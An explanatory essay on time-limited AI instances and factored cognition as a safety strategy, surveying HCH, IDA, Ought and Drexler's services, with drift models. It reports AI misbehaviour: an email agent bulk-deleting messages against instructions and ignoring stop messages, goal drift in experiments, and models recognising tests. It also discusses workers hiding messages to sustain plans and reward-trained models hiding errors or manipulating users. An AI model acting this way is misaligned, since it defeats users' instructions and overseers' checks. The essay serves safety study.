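# Time-limited AI instances and factored cognition as a safety strategy

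## What does it mean to limit an AI's running time and split its work?

Time-limited AI instances combined with factored cognition are a proposed way of getting useful work from powerful AI systems without letting any single one run for long. An operator splits a large task into small pieces, gives each piece to a separate copy of a model, and ends every copy after minutes or hours. The proposal comes from AI safety, a field that studies, among other things, how AI systems might come to pursue goals their makers didn't intend. The reasoning is that a copy that exists for half an hour has little time to start pursuing such goals, though it also has little time to get work done.

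Suppose a research report on pesticides and bees takes forty hours of machine time. A single agent (a model with tools such as web search and a file editor, which works through a task in many steps) could write it in one run. By the thirtieth hour, it would be building on everything it had read and decided so far, including its early mistakes. The work could instead be split among about eighty instances that run for half an hour each. One reads four field studies and returns a page of notes, another recalculates the death rates in a table, and another turns six pages of notes into two paragraphs. Each sees only its own piece, hands in its result and ends. The total is still forty hours of machine time, but pieces that do not depend on one another can run at the same time, so the report may be ready in an afternoon.

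### Weights, instances and context

The model behind all eighty is a neural network. It stores what it has learned in its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how strongly the parts of the network act on each other. Developers produce these numbers through training. The system attempts a task and receives a signal about how well it did, and a program then adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. In Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Holden Karnofsky calls this "black-box trial-and-error", because the developers end up with a system that does the task well but can say very little about how it does so. Deployment is when the trained model is put to use. In most current products the weights then stay fixed, so the model doesn't learn anything from one day's work that it could use the next.

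An instance is one running copy of the model, and many instances can share the same weights. Each has its own context, which is the text it can see while it works, including its instructions, its earlier steps and the results its tools return. If the weights are fixed, only the context changes during a run, so a problem that was absent at the start must come from the context or from chance. Context also has a maximum size. When it fills up, many agents compact it, replacing the older text with a summary.

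When an instance ends, its context is lost. Anything that should outlast it has to be saved in persistent memory, meaning notes, files or changes to the weights that reach later instances. The orchestrator splits the task, hands out the pieces and combines the results. It can be an ordinary program that follows a fixed list of steps, or another instance of the model. If it is an instance, the operator has to decide whether the half-hour limit applies to it too. If the orchestrator runs for all forty hours, the system is much like the single long-running agent with eighty assistants added.

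### Run length, carry-over and goal horizon

Talk of "short-lived" AI tends to run together limits on three different things.

Run length is how long one instance works before it ends, measured in time, steps or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). It is the easiest to control because it needs only a timer or a counter, and test laboratories already routinely impose such limits.

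Carry-over is what passes from one run to the next. A system can have very short runs and no limit on carry-over, and companies sell systems of this kind. *Long-running agents*, a developer guide from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes an agent that "exists" continuously but "runs" intermittently. After about two minutes without work, it hibernates and uses no computing power. A message, an email or a scheduled alarm wakes it, and it loads its stored state from a database and carries on. The guide's main example is a project manager that checks deadlines every morning at nine, gathers progress every thirty minutes and hands work to sub-agents, for weeks or months. It loses open connections and unsaved variables when it stops, but its task list and plan survive any number of restarts. This agent might never run for more than half an hour at a time, yet it may carry over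 three months of accumulated state, which is what matters for safety. Cloudflare recommends the design because idle servers cost money, and short runs adopted for that reason don't limit memory.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how much carry-over can matter. The researchers put agents in charge of a simulated hedge fund, told them to maximise profit, and then sent them messages pressing them to cut emissions instead. Over thirty steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept almost perfectly to its goal. The newer models then took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, with the full record of that run in their context, and ran it for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini-2.5-Flash kept going in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. This finding comes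 from one inherited run, and results from a second setting, a hospital emergency room, suggested that the effect depends heavily on the environment. Still, some models did worse in ten steps after inheriting a drifted run than in thirty steps from a clean start, which suggests that run length is not the only thing that matters.

An AI's goal horizon is how far into the future its aims reach. A system with a short goal horizon is called myopic. Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes gives the example of an AI that aims to gain power, but only over the next few hours. Such a system may still do damage in those hours, but it has no reason to behave well today in the hope of gaining more power next year. Karnofsky mainly fears that kind of patient deception.

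Run length does not determine goal horizon. A person can write a will in half an hour, and a thermostat that runs for years responds only to the present temperature. Similarly, if training had given an instance aims that reach years ahead, it could slant a thirty-minute summary of bee studies to serve them, even knowing it would soon end. The operator sets run length and carry-over at deployment, but the goal horizon comes from training, and nobody can currently read it reliably from the weights. Limits on run length and carry-over, which operators can verify, are therefore partly a substitute for a limit on goal horizon, which they cannot verify.

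An AI's time horizon measures its ability and is easily confused with a limit on its running time. The standard definition comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the testing organisation METR updates as it measures new models. METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and takes the geometric mean of the successful completion times for each task. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. For GPT-5 it was about two hours and seventeen minutes.

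The hours in this measure are the hours a person would need to do the task. METR states that the figure is not the length of time an agent can act on its own, so a time horizon of sixteen hours does not show that anyone has let a model run for that long. METR adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If an agent is four times faster, it takes ten hours to write a report that would take a skilled person forty, and an instance limited to half an hour can do about two hours of human work. The comparison is with a person who is new to the project, such as a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who already knows the project would often need less time.

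### What counts as drift

Drift occurs when an AI's goals, or the instructions it follows, change during operation from what its makers intended and tested. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, describe a hypothetical coding agent that has permission to change certain files. It keeps to them at first but later strays into forbidden directories. An observer could not tell the cause from the behaviour alone. The restriction may have dropped out of the agent's context, the agent may have written down a wrong file path early on and relied on it ever since, or it may have come to treat working code as the goal, regardless of permissions.

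A forgotten instruction apparently caused a much-discussed accident in February 2026. Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, had connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her email. She had told it to suggest what it would archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the summary left out her instruction. The agent began deleting messages in bulk, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it to make it stop. The evidence is thin, since the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) lists a single press report and the diagnosis is Yue's own. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent kept going after she sent it several new messages telling it to stop. But by her account, the agent still aimed to tidy the inbox and had lost one instruction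 because there was too much text. A timer would not have protected against an inbox that could fill the context in a few minutes.

Accumulating errors are a different problem and, strictly, a borderline fit for the definition, because an AI can make them while pursuing exactly what its user asked for. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured them with reversible edits. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back in date order. A perfect model would return the original, so any difference is damage. After twenty such interactions, in documents from 52 professional fields, the three best models had corrupted about a quarter of the content on average, and the average loss across all nineteen models was half.

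Each of those twenty steps was a new session with no memory of the others, so the errors could not have come from one long run. They accumulated in the document, which each new session accepted as it was. This is a worrying result for the eighty instances and their bee report, because a wrong death rate in the third instance's notes can pass through all the later ones without any of them running for more than thirty minutes. However, the experiment did not include any checking between steps, which a sensible orchestrator would add.

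Safety researchers worry most about changed aims. Arike and colleagues define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. In one form, which they call intrinsification, a system adopts a means, such as making money, as a permanent end. They test for early signs of this with a simulated fund, which Menon and colleagues later reused in their own experiment. The agent's real goal is to cut emissions, but its instructions tell it to pursue profit until the fund reaches a certain size and then switch back. The researchers count two kinds of failure after the switch: buying the wrong stocks, and failing to sell those left over from the profit phase. They say that they measure behaviour and make no claim about the model's internal workings. Calling the result a "changed aim" is therefore an interpretation, since an agent that had lost track of its instructions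 could produce similar results.

The remedy for drift depends on its cause. Forgetting is the easiest to fix, because an operator can put the instruction at the top of every new instance's context, and short runs give frequent chances to do this. Accumulating errors require checks against the original material, and extra hand-overs may make them worse. If the AI's aim has changed, a fresh instance helps as long as the change existed only in the old context. If the change has reached persistent memory, the next instance can inherit it. A bad aim that was in the weights from the start is not drift, and a restarted instance will still have it.

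### The two claims behind the strategy

The strategy rests first on the claim that short runs are safer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives some motivation for this claim, reporting that the persistence of long-running models gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use of one such model, OpenAI saw failures that its existing tests had not caught, and it paused access while it built new tests and better monitoring.

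Splitting forty hours of work into half-hour runs lowers the risk of serious harm only if the risk per hour rises as a run goes on, or if ending a run cuts off harms that take longer than half an hour to carry out. It isn't enough that a longer run gives an agent more opportunities to do harm, because the short runs together could provide just as many. If an agent had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing something seriously wrong in every hour, forty hours would carry a risk of about 4 per cent whether one agent worked them all or eighty agents worked half an hour each.

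The other claim is that enough useful work can be split. *Factored Cognition*, by the research organisation Ought, uses the term for breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. Ought's motive was supervision, because a person who can read each step can judge it, instead of only rewarding or rejecting a final answer. Older related ideas include Paul Christiano's HCH, an idealised person who answers questions by consulting copies of themselves, and Eric Drexler's picture of AI as a collection of bounded services.

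Some work can obviously be split up. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than a long task. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. The bee report probably involves both kinds of work. Eighty instances can read the field studies separately, but deciding what the studies show as a whole may require something that has taken in all of them.

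How much is enough depends on what the work is for. Karnofsky's fairly modest hope in Cold Takes is that limited systems could do a great deal of safety research, or patch security holes, before anyone has to rely on unlimited ones. He expects unlimited systems to be more powerful eventually. He also notes that a team of limited AIs could be much more capable and, depending on the details, more dangerous than any of its members.

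The two claims are in tension whenever one instance hands its work to the next. More detailed notes let the instances take on work that would otherwise need one long run, but they also make it easier for a mistake or a changed aim to carry over.

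## How are many short runs combined into long work?

Proposals for getting long work out of short-lived workers are older than today's language models. An early one involved software copies of human beings. Later ones involved a person with endless assistants, a model trained to imitate such a team, and an economy of bounded AI services. These proposals limit their workers in different ways and for different reasons, and the reasons matter when judging whether a current product follows the same plan.

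### Copies restarted from a saved state

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered software that imitates a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's job. An owner could copy such an emulation like any other file. Shulman describes an owner who regularly saves the emulation's state and picks the saved state from when it was working best. For each short task, the owner starts a copy from that state, lets it do the task, then deletes it and gives the computing power to a fresh copy. For a longer job, one copy first learns the background, the owner saves its state, and copies of this second snapshot do the separate parts.

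Shulman thought this might raise output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour or so. He also thought the owner could produce workers with trustworthy motives by putting copies of the saved state through psychological tests and staged situations, and by inspecting the software directly. Experience might later change a copy's values, but a copy that ends soon has little time for that, which is most of the modern argument about drift. Shulman suggested that his "superorganisms", groups of copies that accept deletion for the sake of their shared aims, would agree to time limits to limit such changes.

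A restart preserves whatever the saved state contains, good or bad. Shulman noted that copies of one state could staff a government that enforces a liberal constitution or one that keeps a totalitarian regime in power permanently. The second snapshot is another weak point. It has had experiences that the tested one had not, so the owner would have to repeat the tests on it.

The economist Robin Hanson also describes short-lived copies, but as a forecast rather than a safety proposal. In his book *The Age of Em*, most emulations are temporary copies that end after a short task, in a crowded economy where wages barely cover the cost of running an emulation. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he calls these copies "spurs" and says they work for a few hours before they end or retire.

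### A person who consults copies of themselves

In the post *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first published in January 2016), Paul Christiano imagines a man named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano calls this process HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".

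Let H(q, M) be the answer Hugh gives to a question q when he can consult a machine M. HCH is a machine M for which M(q) = H(q, M) for every q. Since M appears on both sides, it isn't obvious that anyone ever works on the question. If Hugh passes it on unchanged, every copy of him does the same, and it never gets answered.

A reader of the post, Vaniver, described a strategy that does work. Hugh answers any question he can manage and splits the others into smaller ones. Given a mathematical conjecture, he might see that he could prove it with lemmas A, B and C, and send each to a copy of himself. The copy with lemma A might need three smaller lemmas. Eventually, a copy receives something it can prove at once, and each copy returns its proof to the copy that asked for it. The copies may prove the same lemma thousands of times in different branches, because each communicates only with the copy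 above it and those below.

If the questions don't shrink in this way, the equation can have more than one solution. Another reader suggested one in which the machine returns a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that bad solutions might exist and that someone would have to rule them out.

Christiano wanted to specify what a person would conclude after much more thought than anyone has time for, and his definition sets no time limit. A reader introduced one by asking what a finite version could achieve, with ten levels of people who each have one day and can put ten questions to the level below. Christiano guessed that such a tree could start with no calculus and reach general relativity, at least if the workers could also pass each other references to large documents. He added that most people were less optimistic. The tree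 would use about 1.1 billion working days, or three million years. The reader replied that one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus, and adding workers doesn't give any of them more time.

Short runs could be combined by letting the workers share a memory. In Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, the copies in a "weak" HCH can only ask and answer questions, while those in a "strong" HCH can also message each other directly and use a common external memory. Zhu expects that weak HCH would struggle to design a rocket if the people in it knew no calculus. He thinks strong HCH could store what the copies learn and use each copy as a worker in a larger system, like an ant in a colony, but he is unsure how this would work in detail. Because strong HCH relies on persistent memory, it also brings the risk of carry-over between runs.

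### Training a model to imitate the team

Nobody can run HCH, because it needs endless copies of a person. Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is Christiano's plan for training a model with the help of a much smaller team. Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* explains IDA using the example of a personal assistant.

A person, H, first trains a model, A[0], to do the assistant's job as H would do it. A[0] is no more skilled than H, but it is faster and can run as many copies at once. In the amplification step, H does the job with the copies' help. One copy looks for a meeting time, another works out what to order the client for lunch, and another balances the client's budget. The whole team costs more and takes longer than a single copy, but it makes better decisions. In the distillation step, a new model, A[1], learns to reproduce the team's results quickly. H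 then works with copies of A[1], that team's results are used to train A[2], and so on. The whole algorithm is one repeated line:

A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A))

Cotra compares IDA with AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go. AlphaGo Zero's neural network suggests moves, a slow search uses those suggestions to find better ones, and training then teaches the network to predict the search's choices. In IDA, a person who delegates work takes the place of the search.

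The safety argument is that if H is trustworthy and the copies act as H would, the team should be trustworthy, and so should a model that closely imitates the team. Cotra says this works only if distillation doesn't introduce bad aims or lose important values, amplification doesn't introduce bad aims, and some people can solve arbitrarily hard problems by delegating, given enough time and memory. She notes that the procedures for the two steps had yet to be specified and relied on abilities that nobody had yet.

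Early experiments did not test the human part of the argument. OpenAI's *Amplifying AI training* explains that an algorithm supplied the training signal because a human one would have complicated the experiments. This could show whether the cycle works in a simple setting, but not whether a person's judgement is preserved over many rounds.

The plan uses a time limit mainly at the start. Zhu suggests limiting how long the first assistant can reflect on an answer, so that it is too weak to do anything dangerous that its overseer wouldn't recognise. Later models lose this protection as they grow more capable. Zhu stresses that distillation produces general agents trained partly by reward, and that the tree structure does not constrain how they think. The amplified team has to keep them honest by auditing their reasoning at random and penalising any sign of subversion. Even if a distilled model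 answered in two seconds, its short run would not be the main reason to trust it.

### Ought's question trees

IDA assumes that people can split up their thinking, and Ought set out to find out how far this is true. It started with a thought experiment. You have fifteen minutes and a computer to answer a question, and you can delegate up to a hundred tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has fifteen minutes, but runs so fast that you see its answer immediately. Ought asked how much more you could do with this help, and what would change if every copy had a hundred assistants too.

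Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* turns this into a series of designs. One of the simplest is a relay, in which each worker receives the original task, the previous worker's partial answer and the number of turns left. For a task x and three workers, it looks like this:

H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

The innermost worker starts with nothing and leaves notes for the next worker, who revises them for the last one. The notes must be short enough to write and read within fifteen minutes.

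The alternative is a tree of questions. A worker asked for 351 × 5,019 can send out "What is 300 × 5,019?" and similar questions for 50 and 1, then add the answers to get 1,761,669. Different workers answer these sub-questions in their own workspaces and can ask further questions. Each worker has a budget of runs, which stops the tree from growing forever. The worker gives part of this budget to each sub-question and gets back any unused runs. With an unlimited budget, the tree would become HCH.

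A worker with fifteen minutes can't read a long novel, so a question about one, such as "Why did she leave her husband?", can't simply include the whole book. Ought's solution is the pointer, a label that stands for a piece of text or data. A worker can open a pointer and look at the first few sentences, or pass it on unopened. By passing pointers around, workers can sort a list of a million items even though none of them sees more than a few. Pointers may also offer some protection, because if a text would confuse or manipulate anyone who read it whole, it might be possible to split it among several workers who each examine a fragment.

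Ought set the fifteen-minute limit to keep workers' reasoning visible, not because it worried about how a person might change after an hour. Someone who works on a problem for a week develops hunches they never write down, and a model can't learn those from a written record. Ought wanted to record people's reasoning as explicit actions in narrow contexts because it knew of no other concrete way to turn deliberation into training data. If every worker starts fresh and stops after fifteen minutes, almost everything that influences the final answer has to be written down in a question, note or reply, where a supervisor can also read it.

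The time limit was awkward to enforce with real people because they have to wait for answers to their sub-questions. If the clock stops while they wait, they can keep thinking without using up their time. Ought preferred to stop the clock and give the workspace to a different person after each sub-question. This loses any thoughts the first person had not written down, which Ought considered probably acceptable as long as workers could leave notes.

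In 2018, Ought released two prototypes. Mosaic, a web application by Ozzie Gooen and Andrew Schreiber, let people create and edit trees of questions with pointers, but it could not assign work to several users or automate any of it. Ben Weinstein-Raun's Patchwork ran from a command line and was designed as a better basis for multi-user work and automation. By July, Ought had tried Mosaic only informally, with one person filling in the whole tree. Because that person remembered the root question while answering the smallest one, these trials could not show how much harder the work becomes when workers are isolated. Ought acknowledged this limit and later ran experiments with separate participants.

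A tree can also fail even if no worker is careless. In its taxonomy, Ought warned that each step might look sensible on its own while the whole went wrong, because nobody could see all of it. Ought proposed a "reflect" command that would turn the entire tree into data for other workers to examine. Each of those workers would also see only a small part of the tree, and Ought acknowledged that examining it might be as hard as the original problem.

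### Services with bounded tasks

Eric Drexler started from how companies develop AI rather than from a model of human thought. His 2019 technical report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that general intelligence could come from a large collection of services instead of a single agent. Rohin Shah's summary, which has the same title, defines a service as a system that "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". A translation service would qualify even if it translated better than any human and knew a lot about history and engineering. One of the services would create new services, so the collection could eventually cover any task.

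Drexler limits the task, whereas Ought limits the worker's time. He expected training for a narrow task to remove any long-term planning that didn't help with it, much as designing a car for racing removes its luggage space. He hoped a bounded task would produce what this report calls a short goal horizon, which would be a deeper protection than a time limit.

In the discussion below Shah's summary, the researcher Wei Dai imagined a bounded planning service asked for a plan to cure cancer. The service could finish on time and within its budget, yet return a plan that deceives anyone likely to object and ends in human extinction. A person could read the plan and reject it, but someone in a hurry might feed it straight into other machines. Shah replied that the dangerous aims would then belong to the plan and not to the service, and that this seemed easier to deal with, though he couldn't really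 say why. Dai's example is hard to dismiss because the plan could still be carried out after the service stops.

Shah also expected that once developers could build a single general agent, it would outperform the collection of services. In his experience of deep learning, a system trained end to end usually overtakes one that engineers have assembled from parts.

After the release of GPT-4, Drexler returned to his report and acknowledged that language models had complicated its picture. He had expected many specialised systems, but one general model now translates, summarises and writes code, depending on its instructions. He took this as support for his view that general ability can serve narrow roles, and pointed out that persistent memory and communication between models remain optional. However, he found part of the change "far from reassuring", because a model that can play many human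 characters can also play a power-seeking agent, and because general agents looked easier to build than he had thought.

### What a six-level tree costs

Suppose a regulator asks whether a pesticide should stay on the market. The first worker splits the question into five, each of the next five workers does the same, and this continues until there are six levels below the root. The number of runs is

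1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 + 15,625 = 19,531.

At fifteen minutes each, the runs add up to about 4,883 hours, or nearly two and a half years of full-time work for one person. Four-fifths of the runs are at the bottom level, where workers answer without asking further questions.

If all the workers on a level run in parallel and each level takes fifteen minutes, the regulator has an answer after 7 × 15 = 105 minutes. This requires each worker's clock to stop while it waits for replies. A worker might spend five minutes writing questions and, once the replies arrive, ten minutes combining them. Under Ought's preferred rule, a fresh worker would combine them. If that worker also gets fifteen minutes, the 3,906 questions above the bottom level need two runs each, which raises the total to 23,437 runs and the elapsed time to 195 minutes.

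The short elapsed time also requires 15,625 instances to be available at once and questions that don't depend on each other's answers. If every worker must wait for one reply before writing the next question, nothing runs in parallel, and the original tree takes the full 4,883 hours, or about 203 days.

IDA avoids running the tree at all. It starts with a useless model, and in each round a person works with five copies of the latest model. The first round produces a model that imitates one person working alone, the second a team of six, the third a team of 31, and the seventh all 19,531 workers. With perfect distillation, the final model would answer the regulator in a single quick run. But the 19,531 written steps would no longer exist, and a supervisor who wanted to know why the model favoured a ban could read only the model's own explanation.

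### Orchestrators and sub-agents today

Many current AI products are structured like the top of an Ought tree, with an orchestrator and several sub-agents that each start with a fresh context. File names work much like pointers, since an instance can pass on a file's name without opening the file, and token limits work like budgets.

Developers mostly built these systems for performance. Sub-agents can work at the same time, and they keep a large task from filling a single context. Neither benefit requires a time limit on the orchestrator, which often runs until the whole job is finished. In Ought's tree, by contrast, the worker at the root had the same fifteen-minute limit as every other worker.

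Current systems also often let their sub-agents edit the same files. Ought deliberately avoided this in its basic designs, where a worker could create new data but not alter what others were using. Each worker's duty was simply to return whatever would most help whoever had asked. That duty is harder to define if a worker can change something that affects distant parts of the tree without going through its parent. Shared files are useful, and a team of programmers could hardly manage without them, but an orchestrator that reads only the returned summaries can miss a note that one sub-agent has left for another.

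The largest difference is in how the workers learn. Ought places AI systems on a spectrum from process-based, where people supervise the individual reasoning steps, to outcome-based, where they supervise only final results. The model that carries out an orchestrator's subtasks has usually had a good deal of training on outcomes, such as whether its code passes a set of tests, even though the system can look process-based because a person can read the list of subtasks. IDA's first workers were supposed to imitate a careful person, and the case for trusting the team depended on that. If training on outcomes has taught a model to cheat on tests, every instance has that habit, though splitting the work gives a supervisor more places to catch it.

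## Why might a short run be safer than a long one?

Suppose a developer has trained a model, without special safety measures, to answer any question as an average person would after thinking about it for ten minutes. An operator can raise the thinking time without limit, and the compute required rises in proportion. At 1,000 days, the model gives the answer that the person would have reached after nearly three years of continuous thought. With the same compute, the operator could split the question among 144,000 runs of ten minutes each, but it isn't obvious that the short runs would be any safer.

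One practical reason for a ten-minute limit is that a developer who wants a billion examples of human thinking can get ten-minute examples far more easily than 1,000-day ones. The limit then only has to give a worker enough time to read the background and do something useful. Safety depends more on honesty than on the time limit, so training should produce workers that try to answer the question and do nothing else. A dishonest worker could hide a message to other workers in its answer, allowing a plan to continue through any number of ten-minute runs.

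The answer also depends on whether people think about a hard problem in short episodes joined by memory and notes. If they do, a 1,000-day run closely resembles a chain of ten-minute runs, and splitting it changes little except that an overseer can read what passes between them. But months of thought may involve something that never happens in ten minutes. A model trained only on ten-minute examples would have had no chance to learn it, and its answers at 1,000 days could go wrong in ways nobody has tested.

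Even a model that works by simulating a brain may have this problem. If ten minutes takes 100,000 small steps, 1,000 days takes 14.4 billion. Each step is the same kind of calculation, but the later ones start from states of mind that the training never covered. Sometimes that doesn't matter. A network that has learned long multiplication from small numbers may manage large ones too, because the procedure is the same and only has more steps. But a system that has learned to approximate x³ with flat pieces, from values up to 10, may return about 1,000 instead of 1,000,000 when given 100.

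Nobody knows which of these cases long-running models resemble, or after how many hours a run stops reaching new kinds of state. Models also learn from text that took people a long time to produce, such as a paper on a year's work, so their training isn't confined to short thoughts. But such a paper gives the results and leaves out most of the thinking.

### What a time limit can prevent

The simplest argument for short runs is that an operator can keep them within the length that the developer trained and tested. If an agent's training tasks took up to half an hour, then by hour thirty it is working from a context unlike any it met in training, and it might pick up new aims or become incoherent. This is an argument for familiar runs, which need not be short. A week-long run would be familiar to an agent whose training included week-long tasks. A half-hour instance can also start with an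 unfamiliar context if its orchestrator gives it the notes from thirty hours of earlier work.

Short runs are also quicker to test, though this helps less than it seems to. With 1,000 hours of testing time, a developer can watch 2,000 half-hour runs or 25 forty-hour runs. If nothing goes wrong in any of them, the developer can be 95% confident that the risk is below about 0.15% for a short run and about 11% for a long one. But the report on pesticides and bees needs eighty short runs, so the risk that at least one goes wrong could still be as high as about 11%. The developer does gain variety, because 2,000 tests can cover many more kinds of document, instruction and temptation than 25. Tests of any length are less useful if models recognise them as tests. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, sees signs that models are getting better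 at this.

A short run also leaves less time for an agent to reconsider its aims, and there is an argument that long tasks encourage agents to do this. It starts from a skill called stepping back, which means dropping an approach that isn't working and returning to the larger goal to choose another. Someone looking for a light switch in the dark might pat the wall at random, then feel along it methodically, then give up and fetch a phone to use as a torch. An agent that never stepped back would follow its first idea for the whole forty hours, and one that did so every minute would get nothing done, so the best time to step back is when it would change the plan.

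Re-examining its own approach is useful in almost every kind of task, so an agent would get a lot of varied practice at it and might learn to do it everywhere. It could then start to re-examine whether to do what the operator says. Most current safety training makes a model behave well most of the time, but doesn't guarantee that its values would survive long reflection. The model may have learned to be helpful, honest and harmless without learning what to do when these conflict. People who think hard about conflicts between their own moral intuitions sometimes reach conclusions that shock other people, and a model's conclusions could be even stranger.

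The argument depends on four claims: long tasks require agents to reconsider their plans, this skill spreads widely, it spreads to the agent's own values, and reflecting on those values changes them for the worse. If each claim independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true would be 41%. People are a partial counterexample, since they readily abandon a failing proof but can spend decades in a career without asking whether they want it. Researchers could test parts of the argument by copying an agent mid-task, making one copy reconsider its plan, and checking whether the two then act differently.

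Even if the argument is right, a timer gives only modest protection, because a fast model could reconsider its values in a few paragraphs, in much less than half an hour. The small task probably matters more than the timer, since an instance that only has to write one page of notes has little need to step back and question its broader approach. The orchestrator still has to choose between larger approaches, and if it runs for forty hours, it has both the time and the need to reconsider.

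Time limits work better against slow plans than quick ones. A plan to win a manager's trust over several weeks, or to build up money through hundreds of small trades, wouldn't fit in a single half-hour run. The agent would need help from later instances, through messages or persistent memory. But many harmful acts are quick. An instance could copy a password or delete a database in its first minute.

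Splitting the work also gives people more chances to check it. Hubinger thinks people can still understand what current models do by reading the record of a run. Some records are so long and complicated that readers need another model's help, but he attributes this to the amount of material, not to anything beyond human understanding. Short runs help here because a supervisor can read one instance's page of notes beside the four field studies it summarises, and can discard the page without losing the other seventy-nine pieces. Checking gets harder once a model's work is too sophisticated for its supervisor to judge, and a short run doesn't make a proof easier to check if nobody can follow it.

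### A simple model of drift

Some invented numbers can show how much depends on when drift happens. Suppose a job takes 1,000 hours and an agent that is still on course drifts at a constant rate of 0.001 per hour. Once it has drifted, it stays that way until its run ends, and the next instance starts clean. The chance of at least one drift during the job is

1 − e^(−0.001 × 1,000) ≈ 63%.

As with the forty hours of work on the bee report, splitting the job into 1,000 one-hour runs leaves this chance unchanged, but it does change how long the drift lasts. In a single run, the expected number of drifted hours is

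1,000 − (1 − e^(−1)) / 0.001 ≈ 368.

If drift begins during a one-hour run, it lasts about half an hour on average before the run ends. The expected total time spent in a drifted state across all 1,000 runs is therefore about 0.5 hours.

Now suppose that the hourly risk rises during the run and equals 0.000002 times the number of hours elapsed. It starts near zero and reaches 0.002 at 1,000 hours. A single 1,000-hour run again has a 63% chance of drifting. But one-hour runs never reach the dangerous later hours, so the chance that any of the 1,000 drifts is only about 0.1%. Most of the benefit comes from the first few cuts in run length. Ten runs of 100 hours would already reduce the chance to about 10%, and a hundred runs of ten hours would reduce it to 1%.

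The risk might also be highest at the start, when an instance reads its instructions and can misunderstand them. If each start has a 0.1% chance of a misunderstanding that lasts the whole run, splitting the job into many short runs makes at least one such error far more likely. Splitting also doesn't remove a fault in the shared weights. The table assumes a 10% chance of a flaw that affects every hour of work.

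| Source of the problem | Chance of at least one problem: one run | Chance of at least one problem: 1,000 runs | Expected hours affected: one run | Expected hours affected: 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant drift rate | 63% | 63% | 368 | 0.5 |
| Drift rate that rises during a run | 63% | 0.1% | 253 | 0.0003 |
| Misunderstanding at the start | 0.1% | 63% | 1 | 1 |
| Flaw in the shared weights | 10% | 10% | 100 | 100 |

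The expected number of hours worked after drifting matters most for harm that builds up gradually, such as a slanted report. For harm that takes only a moment, the chance of any drift matters more, and splitting the work into short runs doesn't lower that chance if the rate of drift is constant. If a harm needs forty hours of uninterrupted work, no one-hour run could finish it, but a single 1,000-hour run with the same constant rate has a 62% chance of drifting with at least forty hours left.

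The model's assumption that most favors short runs is that every instance starts without drift. If an instance passes its drift to the next through its notes, the 0.5 hours rises back towards 368.

### Do short runs produce short aims?

All this concerns drift during a run. A timer does nothing about long-term aims that a model already has when its training ends. Supporters of short-term AI hope to avoid such aims by giving models only short tasks from the start.

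The computer scientists Barak and Edelman make an optimistic case for this approach. They call a goal short-term if it results in a product that people can judge on its own merits, such as software, a bridge design or a scientific paper. The head of a company has long-term goals, because nobody can assess a strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. By this definition, a short-term goal doesn't require a short run. An engineer may need a year to design a bridge, but the client can check the drawings before anyone builds it.

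Barak and Edelman expect AI to be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive. They argue that the real world is chaotic, so beyond a certain point extra intelligence adds little to long-range planning. They imagine an AI adviser that recommends selling a product at a loss and explains that this will raise the company's market share. Its human boss can follow the explanation and later check the result. An AI chief executive might instead pursue a strategy with no short explanation, like a chess program that sacrifices its queen because of millions of possible continuations. The company's owners would have to trust the AI blindly until the strategy succeeded. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies would work much better outside games, and they doubt that a long-term AI would have a decisive advantage over people who use short-term AI.

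Part of their evidence comes from Swedish army entrance tests. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7 on the cognitive test, while future doctors averaged 7.4, although the executives earned about three times as much. This is weak evidence that intelligence matters little for strategy. The executives still scored well above the average man, and companies also choose them for experience and abilities that the tests didn't measure. Their high pay could suggest that small differences in ability are worth a lot in that job.

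The important claim for the safety of short runs is that short-term systems "cannot by design have any long-term goals". Developers don't directly design a model's goals, so whether this is true depends on what goals training produces.

A developer training a model to write business software could read its code, ask it to explain its decisions and reward it for good reasoning. Or the developer could run the code and reward the model for what happens in the first hour, including how users respond. Running the code is an excellent way to find out whether it works, especially if the model knows more than the person checking it, but this method also rewards the model for making the first hour look good. Even with a goal horizon of one hour, the model might hide errors in the logs, delete complaints or manipulate users into leaving good reviews.

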